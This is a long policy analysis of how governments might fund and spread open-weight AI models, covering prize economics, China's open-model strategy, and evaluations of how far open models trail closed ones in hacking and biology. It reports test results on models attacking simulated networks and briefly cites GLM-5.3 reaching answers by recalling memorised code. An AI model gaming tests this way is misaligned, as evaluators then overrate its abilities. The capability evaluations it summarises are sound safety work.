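Nathan Lambert, who started the ATOM Project, estimated in 2025 that access to 10,000 leading chips would cost at least $100 million, according to a press report quoted on Slashdot. A year later, Hedlin asked for tens of billions. The second figure is a hundred or more times the first, mainly because the two cover different things.

Lambert's figure is the minimum cost of starting one laboratory. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million rents 10,000 chips for about seven months. That leaves out most salaries and the cost of the next model. The ATOM Project later recommended several such laboratories instead of one, which would multiply the cost.

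Newer models show that a single training run can cost even less than $100 million:

- Arcee told reporters that its entire 2025 range of models, including one with 400 billion weights, cost about $20 million with salaries, according to Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*.
- Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips for about two months, as Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour for these newer chips, that comes to about $23 million.
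- Reflection used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks to train the base of Beam, then 10,000 chips for another four weeks to teach it skills such as coding, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*. At the same price, the two phases cost up to $43 million.

But a company that wants to make a good model every year pays for much more than the final training run. It also hires researchers and trains smaller prototypes, some of which it abandons. Deutscher cites reports that Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $6.3 billion for computing, nearly 150 times the estimate for Beam's two main phases. The contract presumably also covers later models and service to customers. Three companies with contracts of that size would spend about $19 billion in total, which is in the range Hedlin has in mind.

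Hedlin also wants frontier models, whereas Arcee says it is trying to match one of the smaller Chinese ones. Hedlin's money is a reward, so it must be large enough to compensate developers for the risk of getting nothing. A government should therefore budget something like Lambert's figure for a laboratory that makes useful open models, and something closer to Hedlin's if it wants several companies to compete with OpenAI and give away the result.

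Nvidia is putting $26 billion into open-weight models, according to the newsletter A Letter a Day. If that is right, the company plans to spend about as much as Hedlin wants from the federal government, and officials would need to show that public money was paying for models that Nvidia would not fund.

### Advance market commitments

Under Hedlin's first proposal, the government would pay American developers when they deliver open models that meet its performance and safety criteria. It would take no shares in the companies, to avoid favouring any of them. Hedlin expects the promise of payment to help developers raise money, because investors hesitate to back a company that gives its main product away.

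A promised prize must be large enough to make up for the chance of not winning it. Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and has a 40% chance of meeting the criteria. The developer also expects $150 million in income from hosting and support, whether or not the model qualifies. To break even on average, it needs the prize to cover the remaining $350 million. Since it has only a 40% chance of winning, the prize must be at least $350 million ÷ 0.4, or $875 million.

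In general, if C is the cost, R the other expected income and q the chance of being paid, the smallest prize that works is:

P = (C − R) ÷ q

A developer trying for a $500 million prize would expect to lose $150 million, even though the prize appears to cover the whole cost. If investors also see a one-in-five chance that Congress won't pay, the chance of collecting the prize, q, drops from 40% to 32%, and the prize needed to break even rises to about $1.09 billion. Congress could avoid that increase by setting the money aside at the start.

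Competition also raises the prize needed if only one developer can win. Suppose two developers each have an independent 40% chance of qualifying. A given developer qualifies alone 24% of the time. Both qualify 16% of the time, and if the government then picks a winner at random, each wins half of those cases. Each developer's chance of being paid is therefore 24% + 8% = 32%. The table extends the calculation to more developers.

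| Developers | Chance that at least one qualifies | Smallest prize, if only one can win | Average cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $875 million | $350 million |
| 2 | 64% | $1,094 million | $700 million |
| 3 | 78% | $1,339 million | $1,050 million |
| 5 | 92% | $1,898 million | $1,750 million |

The government could instead pay $875 million to every developer that qualifies. With three developers, this would cost an average of $1,050 million, the same as the single prize, but would pay for an average of 1.2 models instead of 0.78, because a developer that qualified for the single prize and lost might keep its model closed. If all three qualified, however, the bill would reach $2.6 billion, and the third model might be worth much less to the public than the first.

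These figures make the idea look better than it is because they treat the developers' chances as independent. If a criterion is too hard, they will all fail. Rivals would also take some of each other's hosting income. If each developer's income apart from the prize falls from $150 million to $100 million, a single prize for two competing developers would have to be $1.25 billion.

The criteria are the hardest part to get right. The lead among open models changed hands within three days in October, so a fixed score that looks ambitious when Congress votes may be ordinary by the time a model is ready. The government could instead require a score close to that of the best closed model on the day of delivery, but this would shift more risk to the developer. If that requirement cut the chance of success to 25%, the prize would have to be $1.4 billion.

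Some qualities are also hard to measure. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed prizes for reliable open models proven to contain no back doors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. IFP also says there is no reliable way to detect back doors. Such a prize might encourage good research, but funders cannot yet make payment depend on a model having no back doors. IFP notes that a 2010 law already lets federal agencies run prize competitions, and that they can restrict entry to Americans.

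An advance market commitment can also pay for something that would have happened anyway. Reflection published Beam, and Meta published Muse Spark Open, without any such promise. Investors valued Reflection at $25 billion this year and put at least $150 million into Arcee in September, so the shortage of capital that Hedlin describes doesn't affect every open developer. A government could reduce this risk by setting criteria that no planned model is likely to meet, such as full publication of the training data. The prize can be smaller for a cheaper model. A developer that spends $50 million, with the same 40% chance of winning and no other income, needs a prize of $125 million to break even on average.

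### Preference in government purchasing

Hedlin's second proposal is that federal agencies prefer secure, capable American open models over closed ones where the agencies would benefit most from running and adapting a model themselves. A tax agency with millions of confidential files would be a natural example. The agency risks getting a model that does the job worse than a closed one would, and the developer still has to pay for training before it has a customer.

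A large agency is an attractive customer because it tends to stay with its supplier. IFP points out that governments evaluate and negotiate at length before choosing a supplier, so the first choice may last.

Government purchasing doesn't necessarily pay the developer of an open model. An agency that chooses Beam could run it on its own machines, within the licence, without paying the developer, or it could pay a cloud company to host it. Axios reported in May that Meta already makes its Llama models available to federal agencies through a government partnership. To support developers of open models, an agency would have to buy adaptation and maintenance from them or require the host to pass on a share of its fee.

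A purchasing preference can also protect poor products. If officials must buy open American models and only two or three suppliers qualify, those suppliers have less reason to improve. A sensible rule would give open models a limited advantage in scoring bids, say 5 points out of 100, so that a much better closed model could still win.

### Paid distillation rights

Hedlin's third proposal, that developers of closed models sell distillation rights to American developers of open ones, needs no public money in principle. The buyers would legally get a strong model to use as a teacher. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western laboratories already use Chinese models as teachers, so paid rights might also make American open models less dependent on Chinese ones.

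They would also make open developers pay for something that some may now take for free. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi writes that if the claims about distillation are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

It is less clear why a closed developer would sell. Suppose OpenAI expected to lose $400 million in sales once an open model had learned from its own, because every hosting company could then offer something similar. It would want at least $400 million for the rights. But the open developer would also have to compete with those hosts, and might expect to earn only $150 million from the model. The two couldn't agree on a price unless a government added at least $250 million, and voters may not like subsidizing OpenAI.

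The gap would be smaller if Chinese open models were going to take most of those sales anyway, or if OpenAI sold rights only to last year's model. Either is plausible. A sale would still weaken closed developers' efforts against unauthorised distillation, since a Chinese company could train on the published American model without needing permission.

The buyer bears the risk that the copy performs poorly, but a copy that learns something dangerous puts the public at risk. A contract could reduce the risk to the public by barring the buyer from asking about virology or hacking.

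### Legal safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects companies from liability or penalties if they meet certain conditions. American AI companies want one from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production or divide up customers. If two laboratories agreed to hold back their models until both had finished a safety test, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply. Felstead (2025) finds that fear of breaking antitrust law may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Just Security reports that company lawyers consider the law too unclear to let researchers contact counterparts at other laboratories about security.

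In October 2026, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed protecting laboratories that cooperate on safety and against the theft and distillation of their models. In return, laboratories that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, so software developers can't plan around them.

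The trade costs the government very little beyond the evaluations. The laboratories would give up some sales, and the public would bear the risk that companies use safety talks to discuss prices. Congress could limit that risk by protecting only specified kinds of cooperation and requiring companies to keep records of their meetings.

The proposal has two weak points. A company can decline the protection if it expects to lose more from open releases than it gains from cooperation, and the most successful closed companies have the most to lose. Companies that accept have a reason to publish the weakest model that counts as "capable". A rule could require each release to match what the company's best public model could do a year earlier, as long as the released model passed the evaluation. This would make the trade more useful to the public but less attractive to companies.

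Congress could also simply require publication. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes making large laboratories release small models that are distilled from their biggest closed models and trained in a similar way, so that outsiders could study them to learn about the originals. The requirement would cover companies that refuse a bargain, but some faults appear only in large models, so the small ones would not reveal them. It would also give ordinary users less than the Manhattan Institute's trade, which aims for models good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

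### Paying for use

All of these instruments except purchasing mainly increase the supply of models. A government can instead help people use existing models by paying for hosting, local-language data and staff training. This carries less technical risk because officials can try the model before they spend anything. The money may still be wasted if nobody uses the service or users leave when the subsidy ends.

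Hosting is expensive for small users because they pay for machines that sit idle. An eight-chip server costs about $280,000 a year at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. If each hospital uses it only 5% of the time, up to 20 could share it, provided they don't all need it at once. IFP proposed that the National AI Research Resource host American open models free for researchers and small companies. The US government could offer the same service to universities and hospitals abroad, alongside the packages it promotes through the American AI Exports Program.

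A hospital in Kenya that relied on a free service hosted in Virginia could lose access as suddenly as Fable 5's users did. Public money could pay for servers in Nairobi, which would cost more to set up but would make the hospital's access more secure.

Public money can also pay for local-language data. If doctors and translators prepare 20,000 examples of medical notes in Swahili, a hospital can use them to adapt this year's model and then its successor. Other developers, including Chinese ones, can use them too. IFP sees this as a difficulty for American policy because open datasets don't favour American models. But it is an advantage for the hospital, and a government that sees open models as shared infrastructure would agree.

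Funding the use of existing models will almost certainly help foreign users sooner than funding a new one. The Kenyan hospital could have a hosted model within weeks, and an adapted one within months if the data were ready. An advance market commitment requires a budget from Congress, agreed criteria, investors, a training run and tests, which could easily take two years. Even the ATOM Project, which aimed for speed, allowed 6 to 12 months. Once the new model was released, the hospital would still need a server, Swahili data and someone who knew how to use them.

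Speed is a poor reason to neglect development altogether, because a government can't host a model that nobody has made. An American programme limited to American models would also have to offer some weaker than the best Chinese ones. But hosting costs far less than development. For the price of one $875 million prize, a government could rent about 3,100 eight-chip servers for a year, enough for some 60,000 hospitals at the same rate of use.

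## Whether spreading open models brings influence or bargaining power

Governments that pay to promote their open models abroad expect something in return. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, describes the hope that a country can spread a technology so widely that the rest of the world "gets hooked" on it. China has spread open models more widely than any other country, so its record is the best available evidence of what a country gains by doing so.

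### What China does, and why

China's government has encouraged open AI platforms since its national AI plan of 2017. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, traces the policy through to the "AI+" initiative of August 2025. That initiative set targets for using AI in industry, science and public services. Cities including Beijing and Hangzhou have funded open-source AI. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered cloud companies up to half off their power bills, though data centres there were using only 20–30% of their capacity. The state also subsidises customers who pay for access to models.

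Chinese developers charge low prices even without the subsidies. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index, cost $4.81.

A shortage of chips explains much of this policy. Cheung and Wang report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. When Chinese developers publish weights, outsiders improve the models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adjust their products to run them.

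*Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, describes the models as tools of "economic dominance" for the Communist Party. The companies give commercial reasons. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company had to release its models openly to enter the American market because customers there wouldn't accept paid online access to a Chinese company's model.

In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) add that China wants to undermine the revenue of American laboratories. This could work even if no foreign user became dependent on China. If a company in Jakarta can run Qwen for the cost of hardware and electricity, OpenAI has to charge less there or offer something clearly better.

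Beijing has also built a diplomatic programme around the models. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries with AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to finance development, but say members already have the main benefit because they can download the models. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has promised technical training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

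### Two feedback loops

Luong argues that two feedback loops strengthen China's position. In the digital loop, Alibaba publishes a Qwen model, developers adapt it and publish the results, and Chinese laboratories learn from those results and release a better model, which attracts more developers. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to caption videos, and its version became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

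The other loop occurs in factories. A manufacturer uses a cheap open model to inspect its products, its cameras collect data that isn't available on the web, and engineers use that data to train a better model. One Guangdong factory that inspects products this way reduced its equipment repair rate by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

The factory loop would work just as well if every Chinese model stayed in China, so it is a reason to use AI at home, not to export it. The digital loop gains from foreign users, but mostly when they publish what they make. If an insurer in Nairobi fine-tunes Qwen on its claims files and keeps the result private, Alibaba learns nothing from it. If a developer in São Paulo publishes an improvement, Meta and Nvidia can use it as easily as Alibaba can.

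### Whether China still releases its best models

Chinese developers still publish many, but not all, of their strongest models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Max only as a paid service. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who cared more about revenue. But Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

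The Chinese state is taking more control over these releases. On October 16 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licences. But the draft would ban the export of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

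Exporters have had to register some technology transfers since the day of the announcement, before the rules were final. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported that an account linked to state television said AI companies could continue business "as usual".

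In a July speech quoted in CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), President Xi Jinping urged the audience to "encourage open-source" but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay free to download. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that observers have speculated about a crackdown since January 2025, yet open releases have continued. The autumn releases support Webster so far. But registration gives officials a convenient point to refuse a release, and foreign users would have little warning if they did.

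### What the adoption figures measure

How widely people use Chinese models depends on the measure. They lead in downloads, but Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) estimated in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study from the American research institute RAND, that American models received about 93% of visits to AI chatbot websites in August 2025.

| Measure | Finding | Weakness | Source |
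|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 1.15 billion for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones, by March 2026 | Includes repeated automated requests | Lambert and Brand |
| Derived models | Over 100,000 built from Qwen | Includes compressed copies | Luong |
| Website visits | 93% to American models, August 2025 | Leaves out phone apps and private copies | Wang and Siler-Evans |
| Paid use | Moonshot's income from online access reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3 | No starting figure | Sharma |
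| Investor's estimate | 80% of American startups build on Chinese models | One person's rough guess | Luong |

The figure of 100,000 Qwen derivatives is especially easy to misread as a measure of use. It counts models that people have uploaded to Hugging Face with Qwen as their base, including fine-tuned models, adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a model), blends of several models, and copies compressed to run on smaller computers. If a student fine-tuned Qwen to write recipes and uploaded the result along with eight compressed versions, the count would rise by nine even if nobody used them. The count also leaves out private versions of Qwen, such as one that a bank might use to run its whole call centre.

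The makers can also be Chinese, like ByteDance with its captioning model. So the count can't show how many foreigners use Qwen, let alone how many would find it hard to stop. A survey of which models ministries and companies run, and how long it would take to replace them, would be much better evidence.

Website visits give some evidence of how loyal users are. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese models' share of visits jumped from 3% to 13% in two months. By August it was at most 7%, since American models had 93%. Chinese models did better in developing countries and among China's close partners, and passed 20% in 11 countries. However, a company that has built its software around an open model can't switch as quickly as someone using a free chatbot.

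### From download to political influence

A download gives a foreign government political influence only if the user comes to depend on the model, the supplier can take something away, and the user would change its policies to avoid losing it.

Telecoms equipment shows how a supplier can gain bargaining power over a buyer. In 2006 ZTE, a Chinese state-controlled company, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. Sharma writes that mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Removing such equipment is slow and expensive. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural US networks. The approved costs later reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

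Models are much easier to replace than radio masts. A ministry unhappy with Qwen can keep its copy running while it fine-tunes Meta's or Mistral's model on the same data. Sharma calls a ministry that could do this by next quarter "a shopper" and describes today's dependence on Chinese models as shallow. The developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately built on both American and Chinese models.

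The supplier can still withhold the next version. Sharma considers this the real source of dependence, because a country that stops receiving new models will fall behind. But the threat is hard to direct at one country. Once Alibaba has published a model, anyone can send a copy to Brazil, so Beijing can't supply Kenya while cutting Brazil off. To punish one country, it would have to stop open releases for everyone, which would hurt Chinese companies and send their users to American and European rivals. A closed service is a better tool for pressure, because its operator can block only one country's accounts.

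The clearest example of political pressure over an open model came from the United States. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The United States didn't supply the model, so its influence must have had another source, presumably in part its control over the best AI chips.

### Chips, cloud services and standards

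An open model may give its home country more influence if it leads users to other products that aren't free. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. A hospital that runs these models on its own machines needs neither Alibaba's cloud nor an agreement with Moonshot, but most organisations rent computers.

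Chips could eventually matter more. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Chips from eight Chinese companies could run a later DeepSeek model on the day it was released in spring 2026. If thousands of companies build on models that run best on Chinese chips, some will buy those chips, but that is still a long way off. Sharma says engineers need only days to move a Chinese model to American chips, and Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, with Chinese production limited as well. African sovereign AI projects also rely heavily on American cloud companies. For now, a popular Chinese model may bring as much business to Nvidia and Amazon as to Huawei.

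Some Chinese scholars hope that China's open models will spread its rules abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that accompany them. This is plausible for technical standards. If most local software uses Qwen's format for calling outside tools, a new developer will probably use the same format. It is less plausible for governance, because a hospital in Peru can use Qwen to write discharge letters without Peru adopting any Chinese law.

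### Soft power and built-in viewpoints

A country can also gain influence through soft power, the ability to get what it wants through attraction instead of force or payment. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, another RAND publication, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue that open models are becoming an important part of U.S. and Chinese soft power. An engineer in Jakarta who learned the trade on Qwen, for example, might think better of China and later prefer Chinese suppliers.

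Daniels and Dohmen want the United States to support its open developers more strongly, adjust its export controls, and give companies incentives to use permissive licences. Permissive licences would probably attract users, but companies would give up what little control a licence provides.

Direct evidence that open models change how people see a country is hard to find. Wang and Siler-Evans found that China engages more countries on AI than the United States does, and engages them earlier and more often. But they doubt that embassies have much effect on which models ordinary people use.

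American policy may have helped China more. Within days of the June restriction on Anthropic's models, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare describes the release as a deliberate response. The city had presumably started work on the model earlier, but the restriction gave it a good moment to advertise its independence.

Viewpoints built into a model could influence people who don't know where it came from. Luong warns that Chinese models may censor topics to comply with Chinese political pressure and regulations. Suppose a company in Zambia builds a homework helper on a Chinese model without checking how it handles politics. Pupils who ask about Taiwan may get the Chinese government's position without knowing it. The company could retrain the model to answer differently, and anyone could test it for bias. But most companies will check only the subjects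 they care about, and an unnoticed bias can pass into every model built from the original.

This kind of influence doesn't require users to be locked in, and easy copying strengthens it. It is also limited, because a model used to sort insurance claims will rarely be asked about Taiwan. American models also have viewpoints.

### The American AI Exports Program

Washington's main answer to China is the American AI Exports Program, which carries out the AI Action Plan's idea of selling chips, models and software abroad as one package. The Commerce Department invited proposals from April to June 2026 and received 78, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an article from the Berlin think tank GPPi. Winners can get help with financing, preferential treatment for export licences, and official support in securing deals.

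In principle, at least 51% of the hardware's value must be American, and the models must come from companies that Americans own and control. No package may include a Chinese open-weight model. A foreign company can be the lead supplier of models or hardware only in its home country, and only with a special exemption. Mistral might therefore supply the model for a package sold in France but not in Kenya.

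The programme doesn't require its models to be open. A country that buys a package with a closed model takes on the dependence that open weights are supposed to reduce, and Sharma thinks this is mostly what the United States is selling. The ban on Chinese models may also achieve little, because a buyer that owns its chips could download Qwen after the sale unless the contract forbade it.

GPPi offers two readings of the programme. In the first, Washington has no clear plan, and companies that already sell well abroad may accept government help with deals they would have made anyway. In the second, the programme is an aggressive tool of trade policy. Washington could, for instance, let a country buy restricted chips only if it also bought American models and software. GPPi thinks the truth is probably a mixture. The second reading should worry buyers more because a chip supplier, unlike a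 publisher of open weights, can make one customer wait without affecting the others.

GPPi advises European governments to decide which kinds of dependence they can accept and which they would pay to reduce. Europe could support its own suppliers, which would cost more and mean weaker models for now, or it could secure the best American technology and become more exposed to pressure. Companies such as Nokia, SAP and Siemens might also gain sales by joining American packages. But GPPi expects much of the programme's effort to go to large developing markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies are already well established.

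### Bargaining between rivals

Hedlin gives a different reason for the United States to develop frontier open models: they could make it easier to agree on safety rules with China. Suppose the two governments consider requiring developers to test whether each open model could help with biological weapons before publishing it. This rule would burden both countries if both have frontier open models, but only Chinese companies if only China has them.

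This is plausible, but governments often trade one kind of concession for another. Washington could offer limits on its closed models, or easier access to chips, in return for Chinese limits on open ones. Beijing also has its own reasons to restrict its companies. The commerce ministry said its October proposals were partly meant to prevent misuse of AI that writes malicious software, and it proposed them without waiting for an American model as strong as Kimi K3. Since Hedlin wrote in September, Meta and Reflection have published large open models, so the United States now has something comparable to restrict, though these models are weaker than China's best.

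The main objection to Hedlin's argument is that published weights can defeat a later pause. Suppose the US and Chinese governments spend two years funding open models to strengthen their negotiating positions, then agree to stop. The models their companies had already published would stay in circulation, including in countries that never signed, and anyone with enough chips could train them further. This makes open models harder to bargain away than missiles. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, each could check that the other had done so, but neither Washington nor Beijing could destroy every copy of an open model or confirm that the other had.

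A pause could still be useful because a company that wants to build a model far more capable than the published ones needs a very large cluster of chips, which governments can find and restrict. No pause could lower the level of ability already available in published models, and each new release before an agreement would raise it. A government that wants both an equal stake in the rules and the option of a pause could fund a frontier model and delay publishing its weights until the talks had produced a rule. In the talks, it could offer to withhold the weights in exchange for similar restraint, while the developer earned money by selling access. However, foreign users would have to wait for the open model they were promised.

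Both governments would also need the power to enforce an agreement. Beijing can refuse to register a release, but Cheung and Wang wrote in August that Washington had no legal tool for controlling published weights. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. A president might therefore need a new law, or at least Meta's consent, to keep a promise to Xi that Meta would delay an open model.

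The two governments have not got that far. AsiaOne reports that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In November Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The United States entered both rounds without an open model that matched China's best, so it evidently didn't need one to start talking. It might still need one to get a binding rule on open releases, which would be much harder to negotiate.

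The incident channel could help with open models even without such a rule. If Moonshot or Meta discovered after a release that its model could break into hospital networks, neither government could recall the weights, but one could warn the other in time for hospitals in both countries to start patching their software.

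## How much danger another open model adds

To judge how much risk an open model adds, a government deciding whether to fund it needs to estimate when the public would get a dangerous ability without it, and how much more harm would result from getting that ability sooner. There is good evidence on timing for hacking, but much less for biology. There is very little evidence on the added harm in either field.

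### How far open models trail in hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most careful estimate of the lag. UK AISI tested two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and measured the lag from the release of earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen needed only a technical background, while eight would normally take an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

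The second test was a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released seven months before it.

The estimate of four to seven months therefore reflects two kinds of test, not a margin of error. The low end comes from the short tasks and the high end from simulated networks, which UK AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks imply. UK AISI was more cautious, because it couldn't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. It also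 thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

UK AISI had measured a longer lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But the July study couldn't show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed American models.

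Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed part of the gap within weeks. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The best closed models ran their own code on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

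Zhipu's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The testing company Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). No publicly tested model of any kind had completed one by the end of 2025, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

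Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill came from memory. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had recalled the original code, which presumably made the planted change easier to spot. When a flaw has been in a program from the start, real attackers have no clean original to compare it with. Even so, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, combined several tests and put GLM-5.3 about half a year behind the closed frontier.

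The newest result comes from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It used three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the scores:

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus on every machine, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
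| Similar company with patched machines, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured company with no planted weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These differences could easily be chance because there were so few attempts, and nobody was defending any of the networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released nearly five months after Mythos 5. The lag has therefore stayed about the same since July, but the abilities that become public after it are more dangerous. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have already broken into the third network. UK AISI expects open models to reach that level of ability during 2027.

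### What is known about biology

UK AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and there is no equally careful measure of how far open models lag in biology. The available tests mostly show what the best closed models can do. In April, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 on expert-level questions, and they outscored every human expert.

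Making a virus takes practical skill as well as knowledge. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists on some of the practical steps in assembling viral DNA. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but they had mixed results on tasks that required creativity and couldn't automate the whole process. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), adds that physical laboratory work remains a significant constraint.

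Open models may already have caught up with GPT-5.5 on the knowledge tests. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January, though *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) calls Epoch's definition of catching up "generous". NTI expects the best biological training data to stay with its owners, so the lag could be longer for specialised biological models. A government shouldn't use the lag in hacking ability to argue that a new open model adds no biological risk.

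### Counting the months

Suppose a Chinese company will publish a model with a dangerous ability in month 5. If a government-backed developer publishes an equally capable model in month 4, the public gets the ability one month sooner. If it publishes in month 7, the public gets it no sooner. With F as the month of the foreign release and S as the month of the state-backed one:

months brought forward = F − S, or zero if S is later than F

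But nobody knows F in advance. The table shows the average number of months brought forward under three invented assumptions. In the last column, there is a 10% chance that Beijing stops open releases, so the next foreign model with this ability doesn't appear until month 24.

| State-backed release | Foreign release certain in month 5 | Equally likely in months 3 to 7 | Same, with a 10% chance of month 24 |
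|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Month 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Month 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

Uncertainty about when a comparable foreign model will come out makes a release riskier, because a later date lengthens the period of added risk, while an earlier one can't shorten it below zero. Even a small chance of a long delay has the largest effect on the expected length of that period. China proposed new export controls on AI in October, so a funder shouldn't treat the next Chinese release as certain.

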